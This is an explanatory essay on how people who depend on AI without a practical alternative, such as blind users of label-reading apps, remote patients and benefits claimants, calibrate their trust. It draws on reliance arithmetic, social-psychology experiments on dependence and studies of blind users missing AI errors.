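# Trust calibration among users with no practical alternative to relying on AI

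## What calibrated trust means when the alternative is going without

Trust calibration is how closely people's trust in an automated system matches how well the system works. Researchers first studied it in cockpits, on ships' bridges and in factory control rooms, where a trained operator monitors a machine and can take over. Many people who now use artificial intelligence (AI) cannot take over from it. A blind person alone with a medicine box can ask a phone app to read the label or go without the medicine. A patient who lives hours from a doctor can describe a symptom to a chatbot or wait to see whether it improves. Someone claiming a state benefit may phone the office and reach software instead of a person.

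Each of these people is a captive user, someone whose realistic alternative to an AI system is going without or using a substitute that is too burdensome. Some users are more captive than others. The blind person may have a neighbour who is home in the evenings, and the patient may manage the journey once a year. Economists call what a person gets by walking away the outside option, and the worse it is, the more captive the user is. The usual advice is to trust AI as far as its track record justifies, check what matters, and refuse it when in doubt. That advice assumes the user has a tolerable alternative.

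### Trust and reliance

Most research on the subject takes its definitions from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of work on pilots, plant operators and drivers. The review defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or mechanical agent will further a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour and also depends on circumstances, so an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. The review describes cases of both too much and too little reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

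Trust is the belief that a system will perform well and serve one's interests. Reliance is acting on its output, whether or not one trusts it. Both parts of the belief matter, because a benefits claimant may think the agency's phone software is very competent but doubt that it serves their interests.

Calibrated trust matches a system's reliability, while overtrust exceeds it. Lee and See add that trust should also be specific, following the system's performance across functions and over time. For example, an app might read printed labels almost perfectly but misread one handwritten dose in four. Calibration has to hold for each task, because a user who thinks the app is "pretty good" may be about right on average while trusting it too little on printed labels and too much on handwritten ones.

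Distinguishing trust from reliance is useful for any user and essential for captive users. Raees and Papangelis note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), Lai, Ran and colleagues list reasons for using a technology that are unrelated to trust, including an employer's mandate, the difficulty of switching and the lack of any viable alternative. Even people with plenty of choice use AI they distrust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues observe in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) that many software developers adopt AI assistants despite distrusting their accuracy.

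The patient with only a chatbot has some opinion about how often it is right, as they would with a doctor nearby, and that opinion can be accurate or inaccurate. The question of calibration therefore depends little on whether the patient's reliance counts as trust, which some theorists would deny. According to Allegra Laboratory's *trust a pragmatics of social life*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that trust arises where a person has alternatives to choose between. If he is right, the patient merely depends on the chatbot. *Trust in the face of uncertainty* contrasts that kind of view with the view of the philosophers Løgstrup and Grøn, for whom trust is a basic way of engaging with others and needs no evidence.

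### Three ways of having no alternative

People lack an alternative in different ways, and the remedies differ too.

Some users cannot check an AI system's output without relying on the system itself, because they lack the necessary knowledge, eyesight, shared language or time. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "epistemic dependence" for the position of people who receive guidance but lack the knowledge to verify it. In the paper's experiment, 157 people received course schedules from a human adviser, and in some conditions an AI assistant caught the adviser's mistakes. Every final schedule was correct, but participants trusted the adviser less after seeing a mistake, and the AI's corrections did not increase their trust in the AI. People who cannot judge the advice itself go by what they happen to see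 of how it was produced, which may be a poor guide to its quality.

Other users can check the AI's answers but cannot leave the provider. A claimant may know that the agency's phone software has misstated a rule, and may have a charity's leaflet to prove it, but only the agency can pay the benefit. There is little research on users in this position. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that few studies have directly examined, in real settings, how consumers doubt, check and rely on organisations' AI advisers.

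The remaining group has no alternative to AI. The rural patient cannot see a clinician, although nobody imposed the chatbot on them and they can stop using it at any time or compare it with another chatbot.

These conditions often occur together, but not always. A second-opinion service would help a patient who cannot check the system's output, but not a claimant whose agency ignores second opinions. The claimant would benefit instead from a legal right to speak to a human official, which would not help the patient. Judging a particular case therefore requires knowing what alternative the user actually has, whether they can check the output, who chose the system, and what happens when it fails.

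### When relying pays

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the outside option changes what a sensible person does. Say that a right answer is worth B = 100 to the user, that acting on a wrong one costs L = 100, and that going without the system is worth U. If the system is right with probability p, relying on it is worth pB − (1 − p)L on average. Relying beats the outside option when that sum exceeds U, which rearranges to

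p > (U + L) / (B + L).

Suppose the user can walk to a nearby pharmacist who will read the medicine label, and that this option is worth U = 60 after allowing for the inconvenience of the walk. Relying on the app is then the better choice only if the app is right more than 80% of the time. If there is no pharmacist and U = 0, the threshold falls to 50%. If going without is itself harmful, for example because the person misses a dose they need, and U = −40, the threshold is 30%.

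Suppose three users, one at each value of U, all know that an app is right 60% of the time. Relying on it is worth 20 on average. The user with the pharmacist should not rely on the app. The other two should, although they will act on four wrong answers in every ten. All three have perfectly calibrated trust, but an observer who saw only their behaviour would think the two who used the app were credulous. Heavy reliance by captive users is therefore not proof of overtrust.

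This does not justify relying on just anything, because a wrong dose can be much worse than a missed one. With L at 400, the bar rises back to 80% for the user with U = 0 and is 72% for the user with U = −40. A sick person without a doctor may well face both a bad alternative, which lowers the bar, and the risk of a harmful error, which raises it.

Lee and See already accept that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. They also cite a study of a car navigation aid in which the system's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The formula predicts that reliance would hold up better in the unfamiliar city, because drivers there had less to fall back on. It does not explain why their trust also held up better, since a wrong turn is the same evidence about the device in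 either city. Perhaps drivers who know the streets notice more of the wrong turns, or perhaps some of the difference came from motivated trust, the habit of trusting someone or something because one needs it to be trustworthy.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, reaches a similar result by simulation. Four hundred simulated people repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI answer unchecked, or check it. Biswas scores overreliance by how much unchecked use leads to wrong or partly wrong answers, and separately scores regret, the value a person loses compared with the best choice open to them. On hard tasks, weak AI produced more overreliance than strong AI (0.280 against 0.119) but much less regret (0.167 against 0.441), because people with weak AI were often choosing between two poor options. The overreliance score also cannot fall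 to zero. If an AI system is fully right 80% of the time, half right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting its answers is the best policy, a perfectly informed user still scores 0.15. The sizes of these effects depend on the parameters Biswas chose and are not estimates for real users, but the two scores can differ for real users too because of how they are defined.

### What a check is worth

If reliance alone does not reveal overtrust, its cost has to lie somewhere else, and the likeliest place is verification. Write e for the error rate, 1 − p. Suppose a check catches an error with chance d and never rejects a right answer. When it does catch one, the user avoids the loss L and gets the outside option U. Before counting its own cost, the check is worth

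e × d × (L + U)

each time. With e = 0.1 and d = 0.5 that comes to 8 for the user with U = 60, 5 for the user with U = 0, and 3 for the user with U = −40. Finding out that an answer is wrong is worth less to a person who has nowhere to go next.

The same feature appears in Biswas's simulation, where a wrong answer scores zero and the benefit of catching one is proportional to the person's chance of solving the task alone. Someone with no such chance gains nothing from catching it. These users lack a fallback, meaning a person or service they can reach when the system fails or is in doubt. If a check takes time and effort worth 4, the users at 60 and at 0 should check and the user at −40 should not. The formula assumes that the fallback after a failed answer is no worse than the alternative beforehand. This slightly overstates the fallback's value, because a pharmacist, for example, may have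 closed by the time the user catches the mistake.

Real checks also reject some right answers, and this hurts captive users most. Each false alarm leaves the user worse off by B − U, the difference in value between a right answer and the outside option, which grows as the outside option gets worse. The table adds a 5% false-alarm rate to the same invented example.

| Outside option U | Accuracy above which relying pays | Value of the check, no false alarms | Value of obeying the check, 5% false alarms |
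|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.8 | 8 | 6.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| −40 | 0.3 | 3 | −3.3 |

About 47% of the answers that this check flags are right. The user with U = −40 needs only a 30% chance that an answer is right, so that user does better to act on a flagged answer, even though a bystander would see this as ignoring a warning.

Overtrust does harm when a user skips a check worth making. Suppose that making the earlier check without false alarms subtracts 2 from the user's total, and that the user has U = 0. The check is worth 5 before that subtraction. A user who believes the error rate is 0.02, when it is 0.1, values the check at 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 and skips it, for a net loss of 3 every time. How often this user accepts answers doesn't reveal the mistake, because relying on the AI is the right choice at both 90% and 98% accuracy. The same false belief makes a fallback seem hardly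 worth finding. A helper who raised U from 0 to 60 would raise the value of the check by 3, but the overtrusting user would estimate that gain at 0.6 at most.

By this arithmetic, a person with good alternatives loses more per skipped check than a captive user does, 6 instead of 3. But that person can avoid bad systems. Captive users rationally use systems that others would refuse, and those systems make more errors. If the app is right 60% of the time, the check is worth 20 to the user with U = 0, while the user with the pharmacist doesn't use the app at all. A captive user who mistakes that app for one that is right 98% of the time gives up 18 on each use.

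How much effort it takes to check an answer depends partly on design. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that cited sources make checking easier, whereas explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. A citation helps only someone who can get to the source and read it. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes ordinary ways of checking, such as comparing an answer with a trusted source, asking several AI models or asking a local expert. It points out that researchers have paid little attention to the total burden of this routine checking on people whose circumstances are scarce in the training data and who therefore get less dependable answers.

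It is not settled whether trust reduces checking. Drawing on experiments with plant controllers, Lee and See say that operators may monitor automation less when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no detectable association between trust and double-checking (a correlation of 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17). About two thirds said they double-check before acting.

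The two findings may be compatible. Most of Pyae's respondents were students, largely in computing and engineering, who can look something up in seconds. When a check takes so little effort, it is worth making whether they think the error rate is 2% or 10%, so trust makes no difference. The user's belief about the error rate affects whether a check is worthwhile only when checking takes substantial time or effort, as it usually does for captive users. Pyae's evidence is also self-reported, with one survey item per behaviour, and it gives little reason to expect captive users to check regardless of trust.

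### Why the usual measures assume a user who can refuse

Researchers mostly measure reliance by observing whether people take advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the method to older research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "adviser" and decides what to do. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI. In 20 of them, people answered on their own, saw the AI's answer, and could then revise theirs. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which the person agrees with the AI, and the switch fraction is the share in which they change their answer after seeing its advice.

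Neither number reflects whether the advice was right, so researchers have added finer measures. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines four outcomes. A person who starts out right and gets wrong advice either keeps their answer (correct self-reliance) or switches (over-reliance). A person who starts out wrong and gets right advice either switches (correct AI reliance) or keeps their answer (incorrect self-reliance). The scheme doesn't classify cases where the person and the system agree from the start.

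In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formally define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from their own. They explicitly assume that the person can make their own prediction in each case, and say that reliance is difficult even to conceive of otherwise.

The blind person with the medicine box makes no initial prediction to switch from, so the switch fraction is undefined. If the person acts on whatever the app reads out, the agreement fraction is 100%, and so is the share of wrong answers accepted, a common measure of over-reliance. Both figures are the same whether the user thinks the app is right 60% of the time or 99% of the time, though only one of those beliefs can be calibrated. The measures don't fit the claimant for a different reason. The claimant may have a firm and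 correct answer about their own case, but in all the studies in the review the human makes the final decision, which a claimant cannot do.

When people can refuse an AI's advice, how often they accept it reflects how much they trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had doctors diagnose 30 cases each with a simulated AI assistant. The doctors accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. But these doctors were right 74% of the time unaided, and they learned the true diagnosis after every case. Users with no alternative to AI may have neither the ability to do the task unaided nor feedback on the AI's accuracy. In that case, a high acceptance rate is very weak evidence of what they believe about the AI.

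Guo and colleagues also offer a partial fix. They score decisions by what people gain or lose, and they split the shortfall into two parts: the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the loss from failing to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. One could replace the person's own prediction in their framework with the outside option. For many captive users, the loss from relying too often would then be close to zero, while the loss from not telling good answers from bad could be large.

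A more direct approach is to ask people how accurate they think the system is and compare their answers with its actual accuracy. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) did this with 418 people in the United Kingdom, who each rated 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Participants did not have to accept or refuse the assessments, so the method would work equally well for people who cannot refuse. Only one of the introductions to the system reliably affected calibration, and only on the case-by-case ratings. It described the system's limitations, for example that a small rotation or blur in the photograph could change its verdict. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants were never told which assessments were correct, and people who cannot check an AI's answers are often in the same position.

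## Experiments on dependence and trust between people

Having no alternative to an AI system may itself change how accurate people believe it is. Suppose two patients have read the same things about a medical chatbot and seen it give the same advice, but one lives next to a clinic and the other lives five hours from one. If the remote patient rates the chatbot more highly, the cause could be motivated trust, since both patients have the same evidence but the remote patient has more need of a trustworthy chatbot. Social psychologists have tested this idea on people who depend on business partners, bosses and governments, and their results conflict.

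### Two predictions about the weaker party

*More Power Means Less Trust* is Eller College of Management's account of research by two of its professors and a Stanford sociologist. It gives the example of a wealthy landlord who offers a single mother a home she badly needs. He wants a deposit now but has not drawn up a lease. He owns properties across the city and can easily find another tenant, while she has nowhere else to go.

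Many sociologists would expect her to be wary. They think people trust someone when they expect that person to take their interests into account, for example because the person values the relationship and wants it to last. Schilke, Reimann and Cook call this the encapsulated interest account in *The Sociology of Trust*. The landlord loses little if this tenancy goes wrong, so a mother who reasons this way should trust him less than he trusts her. According to *General Exploitation Theory*, dependence does make a person easier to exploit, because a dependent person has more to lose by resisting or leaving, although many people depend on someone who never takes advantage of it.

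Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Normal Acts of Irrational Trust*, predict that depending on someone makes people more inclined to trust them. Following the sociologist Richard Emerson, they define dependence by how much a person wants what a relationship offers and how hard it would be to get it elsewhere. Depending on someone who might do harm causes anxiety, which people reduce by seeing the other party as trustworthy. They therefore judge that party's reputation and past behaviour more favourably than an outsider would. Weber and colleagues call this the motivated attributions model. They use it to explain why people sometimes take a large risk on a stranger at the start, when a careful person would begin with small risks and increase them as the stranger proved reliable.

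They cite a well-known investment game as evidence of such leaps. Each player received $10 and could send any part of it to an anonymous stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever the player sent, and the stranger decided whether to return any of it and how much. Players sent slightly more than half of their money on average, and five of the 32 sent all of it. This is more trust than narrow self-interest predicts, but all the senders were in the same position, so the game can't show whether dependence was the cause. Researchers could test that only by making some players more dependent than others.

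### Four experiments on weak and strong partners

*Power Decreases Trust in Social Exchange* (Schilke, Reimann and Cook, 2015) reports four studies of how power affects trust between people. *Who you gonna trust?* (Reimann and Schilke, 2015) describes how each study worked.

In the first experiment, participants negotiated over a consignment of mobile phones. The researchers varied how good a fallback buyer each negotiator had if the talks failed. Negotiators with a good fallback rated their partner lower on a trust questionnaire than those with a poor one. Of the four designs, this is the closest to a captive user's position because the researchers changed the fallback directly.

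In the second study, which used the investment game, players who could switch partners sent less money than players who could not.

In the third and fourth studies, participants imagined being a typist approached by a new client. They could type a free sample, trusting the client to come back with paid work, or save their time. The researchers varied how urgently the typist needed the business and how much the client depended on the typist. Participants in the stronger position were less willing to take the risk.

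The fourth study also examined why people in a weak position trust more. Its statistical analysis suggests that a weak position makes people more hopeful about their partner, that hope makes the partner seem more benevolent, and that this perceived benevolence leads to trust. The researchers also asked whether the partner seemed able to do what was needed (ability) and likely to do what was right (integrity). According to Eller College of Management, only benevolence explained the extra trust, and ability and integrity had no significant effect. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that a weak position increases trust, because the researchers controlled who had power but not who felt hope. Something else that accompanies a weak position could have produced both the hope and the trust.

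### Whether the weak trusted more or just needed more

Wu and Wilkes (2016), in *Durable power and generalized trust in everyday social exchange*, objected that participants with power had better alternatives and so did not need to trust their partners. The experiments may therefore have measured what research on AI calls reliance rather than trust.

The typist studies show how this could happen. A typist who is short of work gains more from a new client than a busy typist does, so typing the free sample is worthwhile even when the client is less likely to return. The two typists may therefore act differently even if they believe the same things about the client. Similarly, a user with no alternative can sensibly rely on a less accurate app.

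The objection is therefore strong against the money sent in the second study and the free samples in the later ones. It is much weaker against the first study, where negotiators rated their partner's trustworthiness, and against the ratings of benevolence in the fourth. Schilke, Reimann and Cook (2016) stood by their finding in *Power, whether situational or durable, decreases both relational and generalized trust*. *Lower social status predicts greater behavioral trust in social exchanges* provides further supporting evidence. It applies the motivated attributions model to social class and attributes the greater trust of lower-status people to their lower sense of power, but it has the same weakness as the typist studies because it measures trusting behaviour.

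*Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* proposes another explanation, which requires no motive. People deciding whether to trust may think about their own possible gains and losses and neglect the other side's incentive to betray them. The single mother might hand over the deposit because she is thinking about the home and has not considered how little the landlord would lose by cheating her. That would explain why she doesn't foresee exploitation, but not why she thinks him kinder than a woman with three other offers would.

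### Dependence on governments and employers

People who think well of whoever they depend on may also avoid information that could prove them wrong. Shepherd and Kay (2012), in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, tested this with attitudes to government. They drew on system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to see the social and political system they live under as legitimate. They proposed that when people find an issue too complicated, they feel helpless about it, feel dependent on the government to handle it, trust the government more, and then avoid information that could disturb that trust.

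In three of the five studies, participants read either a plain or a jargon-filled description of an energy technology or the economy, then rated from 1 to 9 how much they trusted the agencies in charge of it. Effect sizes in the table are the differences between the two groups in standard deviations.

| Participants | Subject | Trust after the plain text | Trust after the complex text | Size of effect |
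|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 students | Two kinds of fusion power | 5.39 | 6.31 | 0.61 |
| 46 students | Biofuel | 4.53 | 5.37 | 0.61 |
| 58 Canadian adults | The economy in a recession | 3.66 | 4.94 | 0.75 |

Shepherd and Kay point out that, other things equal, people should be less confident that anyone can manage something more complicated. The biofuel study also measured dependence by asking participants how well pictures of one figure depending on another represented the relationship between the public and the government. Those who had read the complex text thought the pictures fitted better, and this partly explained their higher trust.

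The other two studies were about avoidance. Shepherd and Kay told 163 Americans that the country had either 40 or 240 years of recoverable oil left. Those who found energy policy complicated were more inclined to "turn a blind eye" to the problem, but only if they had read that the oil would last 40 years. In the other study, run in early 2011 during the recovery from a recession, 197 Americans read either a plain or a complex explanation of the economy and then rated their interest in articles about it. Among those who read the plain explanation, the people hit hardest by the recession were the most eager to read bad news about the economy. This eagerness disappeared among those who read the complex one. Badly affected people who read the complex explanation avoided articles with gloomy or vague titles more than those who read the plain one, but they did not avoid articles with cheerful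 titles.

The cheerful articles help to rule out theMORE innocent explanation that people lose interest in bad news about the economy because they can't do anything about it. Users with no alternative to an AI might ignore its errors for a similar reason, since finding out that an answer is wrong is of little use to them. In the Canadian study, people given the complex text did tick fewer things they could do to get through the recession, about five from a list of 18, compared with about seven for the others. But if that had made them lose interest in the subject, they should have lost interest in good news too, since it is no easier to act on.

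The individual results are fragile. The first two trust effects barely reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A study with about 24 people in each group would miss an effect of that size almost half the time, so the true effects could be much smaller than those in the table. The evidence for the full sequence from complexity to avoidance comes from the 58 Canadians, who answered the questions in the same order as the theory's steps.

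Shepherd and Kay also describe earlier experiments in which reminding participants how hard it is to leave a system made them more forgiving of its faults and more critical of people who criticised it. In other experiments, making students feel more dependent on their university led them to support its funding decisions.

*A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar pattern in five studies. In a nationally representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job for money saw their supervisor's authority as more legitimate. In another study, people who felt more powerless in general saw the economic system as more legitimate. The remaining three studies were experiments in which making participants feel powerless led them to defend the social system more, even after they had read explanations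 of race, class and gender disparities that blamed the system. It also led them to see government authorities as more legitimate than participants in a baseline condition did.

Legitimacy differs somewhat from trust, since a benefits claimant may accept the agency's right to decide the claim and still expect its phone software to get the facts wrong. The survey of employees has a further problem, because people who expect to need a job for years may have chosen employers with decent supervisors. People who stay silent about a bad supervisor may simply fear retaliation.

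In the largest test of a related idea, people who placed themselves higher in society saw the system as more legitimate. The idea was that people at the bottom might see it as more legitimate than people at the top do, if they have the most to gain from believing that it is fair. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (2020), by Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues, including van der Toorn, covered 12,788 people in 66 samples from 30 countries. The researchers also tested eight circumstances that might reverse the pattern, including high inequality, a meritocratic culture and low self-esteem. Some weakened the link between status and legitimacy, but none reversed it.

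This is strong evidence against the idea that disadvantaged people generally think well of the system they live under, but weaker evidence against motivated trust, because a person can have low status without depending on anyone in particular. People with low status have also had years to observe how the system treats them, so they may feel some pull towards thinking it fair and still conclude from experience that it isn't. Participants in an experiment have only just met their partner, so they have less evidence to counter such a pull.

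### Unequal partners compared with equal ones

Schilke and colleagues compared people in strong positions with people in weak ones. A difference in trust between the two groups could arise because weakness raises trust or because strength lowers it. There is some reason to suspect the second, since people who hold power but might lose it trust others less because they worry about losing it. Only a comparison with people of equal power can separate these explanations.

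In *Relative power and interpersonal trust*, Du Plessis, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found across 24 studies with 10,531 participants that two people with unequal power both trust each other less than equals do. They argue that this is because inequality makes people see a conflict of interest. In line with this, the effect shrank when the two people had a common interest because they were on the same side in a competition between groups.

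The *Supplemental Online Material for Relative Power and Interpersonal Trust* describes 16 of these studies. In several, participants thought of someone at work with more, less or the same power as themselves and said how much they trusted that person. In others, participants were given the role of supervisor, colleague or subordinate. In 13 of the 16, participants with less power than the other person trusted significantly less than equals did on at least one measure.

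Two of the 16 studies separated trust based on feeling, which depends on whether the other person seems to care, from trust based on judgement, which depends on whether that person behaves predictably. If hope makes a powerful partner seem kind, the weaker party should at least score high on trust based on feeling. In both studies, the weaker party scored lower on this kind of trust than people with equal power did. In one, the weaker party also scored lower than the stronger party, the reverse of what Schilke and colleagues would predict.

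One of the supplementary studies closely replicated the investment game by Schilke and colleagues, in which some players could switch partners and others could not. The weaker players did not send more money. They sent slightly less, but the difference was not significant. This is weak evidence either way, because each group had only about 50 people, and a study of that size is likely to detect only differences larger than about half a standard deviation. Du Plessis and colleagues also consider whether their version was less realistic than the original, and they discuss Wu and Wilkes's objection that the game shows how much people depend on trust rather than how much they trust.

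The two groups of researchers may disagree partly because they mean different things by power. In most of the work by du Plessis and colleagues, the powerful person is a boss. Participants who think of a real boss also draw on what they know about that boss, including past disputes over pay or workload. In the experiments by Schilke and colleagues, the powerful person is a stranger, and the weaker party is weak largely because they have no good alternative. Captive users are more like the weaker party in these experiments. That would favour the finding of greater trust, but the one close replication of that kind of weakness found no effect.

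In five preregistered experiments, *Power Dynamics and the Reciprocation of Trust and Distrust* (Mooijman, 2023) found that people return both trust and distrust more readily when the person who shows it first is powerful. They assume that a powerful person acts from conviction rather than necessity. A claimant whose agency begins by checking for fraud may well respond with distrust, however much they need the money. Outside the laboratory, other factors usually vary along with power. Weiss, Michels and colleagues (2021) tracked more than 4,500 everyday interactions among 427 people and found that trust was generally high but varied with power imbalance, conflicts of interest, uncertainty and how close the two people were.

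Dependence alone therefore doesn't reliably raise trust. The evidence shows at most that it can raise trust when people know little about the other party and see no obvious conflict of interest. Many people meet a new AI system under those conditions.

### Goodwill and accuracy in software

An app that reads medicine labels has no goodwill in the ordinary sense. Its user can still have hopes about the company that makes it, or about a humanlike assistant that seems to care. It is unsettled whether such hopes work as they do between people. In *The Sociology of Trust*, Schilke and colleagues ask whether existing theories of trust still apply when people deal with autonomous technology, and leave this to future research.

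If they do apply, hope should matter more for some systems than for others. Suppose a system acts in the user's interest with probability g, and gives the right answer with probability a when it does. Suppose also that an answer shaped by someone else's interest is always wrong for the user. The chance of a right answer is then g × a, which is 72% if g = 0.8 and a = 0.9. A user who judges the system's skill perfectly but assumes, out of hope, that it always acts in their interest will expect 90%. For the label reader, g is close to 1 because the company has little reason to misread a label, so hope can barely raise the user's estimate above the true chance. Hope can raise it much more when an insurer runs the chatbot or when the company earns money by keeping people talking.

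Beliefs about accuracy may be less open to wishful thinking, since the fourth study by Schilke and colleagues found no significant effect of weakness on perceived ability. But a non-significant result does not show that the effect is zero, and Shepherd and Kay's results suggest that it sometimes isn't. Their trust questions were largely about competence, such as whether the agencies "know what they are doing", and people gave higher ratings when they felt unable to understand the issue. A patient who finds medicine bewildering may likewise come to think that a chatbot understands it well, and sees few outcomes that would correct this belief.

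The explanation given by du Plessis and colleagues also suggests that dependence could affect trust differently from one system to another. A claimant who phones a benefits agency can see that the agency might save money by refusing the claim, so dependence could make that person more suspicious. A blind person using a label-reading app can see no such conflict, so dependence could make that person more trusting. A humanlike design might weaken the claimant's suspicion. Stanford University's *The less powerful are more generous with trust than the powerful* reports that Cook and her co-authors suggested weak parties trust a powerful partner more when that partner feels socially or physically close. They offered this idea, which they had not tested, to explain why only 24% of Americans said in 2014 that they trusted the federal government, while trust in local politicians was often high. If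 they are right, people might trust a friendly voice on the phone more than the distant organisation that runs it, even though the voice follows the organisation's instructions.

Motivated trust also loses one of its advantages when the other party is software. Weber and colleagues describe an experiment with the investment game in which players did best by sending all their money, second best by sending none, and worst by sending a small or moderate amount. Recipients took a full transfer as a sign of trust and felt obliged to repay it. Trusting a person beyond the evidence can therefore make that person more trustworthy, but trusting a label reader does not make it more accurate.

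A direct test would give all participants the same AI system with the same track record, and give a randomly chosen group access to a human expert as well. Participants would then estimate how often the system is right and, separately, how far it serves their interests. If those without the expert gave higher estimates of accuracy, dependence would be distorting the belief people use to decide whether the system's answers are worth checking. If they gave higher estimates only of how far it serves their interests, showing them the system's error rate would not correct the mistake. They would need to know who pays for the system and what that party wants from it.

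## Blind people and image descriptions they cannot check

A company that makes a label-reading app gains nothing by misreading a label, so its blind users have little reason to doubt its motives. But they need to know how accurate the app is, which is hard to learn without seeing the label. In most interviews about how far they trust such apps, blind people came across as careful sceptics, yet when researchers tested how many mistakes blind people catch, participants missed many of them.

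### The apps and the people they replace

Microsoft's Seeing AI has separate modes for short pieces of text, whole documents, product barcodes, colours and scenes. The user points the phone's camera and hears the result. Be My AI is part of Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. The user takes a photo, a large language model writes a description, and screen-reading software reads it aloud. The user can then ask questions about the picture. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind users, and almost all liked how thorough Be My AI was. It described the foreground and then the background, whereas a sighted person might offer a sentence or two.

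Taking the photo is itself difficult. A user interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) found prescription bottles hard to read because the text curves around the bottle, which has to be turned under the camera. For a flat page, Seeing AI announces which edges are in view, but the user has to work out which way to move the phone. When an answer is strange, the user often can't tell whether the model or the photo caused it.

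Most of these users could also get help from people. All 26 people in the study by Alharbi and colleagues used Seeing AI, but 22 also used Be My Eyes volunteers and 16 used Aira, a paid service with trained agents. Their alternative to AI was usually slower, more expensive or more awkward help, and only sometimes no help at all. A person with a sighted partner may lack a practical alternative only when the partner is out.

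Human help has drawbacks besides cost. In *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025), 20 blind users explained why they hesitated to call a volunteer even when they could do so by pressing a button. Volunteers vary in skill, and switching to one means starting again with a stranger after spending time on the AI. One woman said that people assumed from her age that she could do little, and described everything when she wanted one small fact. Relatives know what the person wants, but they get tired of being asked.

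Every option also exposes something private. A volunteer who reads out a utility bill may see the account number, and a relative who reads out a test result learns what it says. One of Alharbi's interviewees had his father show him where to point the camera to capture only the amount due. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who valued being able to keep personal matters from family and friends. To do so, they sent pictures to companies whose data handling they could not inspect. One said she had been warier at first, but that "convenience kind of wins".

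Blind users generally choose these apps themselves, unlike benefits claimants, who cannot choose an agency's phone software. But they don't choose the model inside the app, which the company can replace at any time. They may also have few companies to choose from. Some people Dey and colleagues interviewed avoided companies they distrusted, while others put their distrust aside when a tool was the only accessible one.

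### Scepticism in interviews, missed errors in tests

The evidence of overtrust starts with a study of image captions on Twitter. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind people go through 14 tweets with computer-written captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers told participants that some captions would be wrong and that an opening such as "I'm not really sure" meant the software had low confidence.

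A tweet from Hillary Clinton said that some people think "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking on stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the tweet and the caption by supposing that the skateboarder was an old man. She had told the researchers that she only half trusted the captions and always asked her daughter to look at a photo before she shared it. Yet she said she would probably have shared this one, which would have annoyed friends who had agreed to keep off politics. Another picture, beside a headline about gay people in Italy, showed two statues of David, but the caption described someone with a tennis racquet. A participant who heard it concluded that the player might be gay.

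MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people to see whether wording could make them more suspicious of captions. Some heard how likely each caption was to be right, and others how likely it was to be wrong. Overall trust was the same in both groups, at about 3.9 out of 5. But when a caption didn't fit its tweet, people who heard about the chance of error trusted it slightly less, 1.8 against 2.0 on a three-point scale. When the caption did fit, the wording made no difference.

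Designers would want this pattern, but the effect was small and may have come partly from phrases that weren't equally strong. At the lowest confidence level, one group heard that the software was "only sort of confident" and the other that it had "absolutely no idea". The method also works only if the software's confidence is accurate. One caption for a picture of an alligator gave a 98% chance that it showed a horse.

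Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, directly measured how often users notice a wrong label. They gave 12 blind and low-vision people an app and 15 groceries, including Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. Participants went through the set twice at home, photographing each item, listening to the app's label, and saying whether it was right and how certain they were. The app was right 76% of the time. Participants caught 49% of its errors on average and did no better on the second round. Even so, eight of the 12 denied that errors were hard to spot.

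Accepting a label is the best guess whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, so accepting wrong labels doesn't prove overtrust. How certain people felt is better evidence. They were certain or very certain in 84% of the cases where they accepted a wrong label, and in 90% of the cases where they accepted a right one. Feeling certain was therefore a very weak sign that a label was right. Given the average number of labels of each kind, about 86% of the labels people accepted with certainty were right, compared with about 79% of those they accepted with some doubt.

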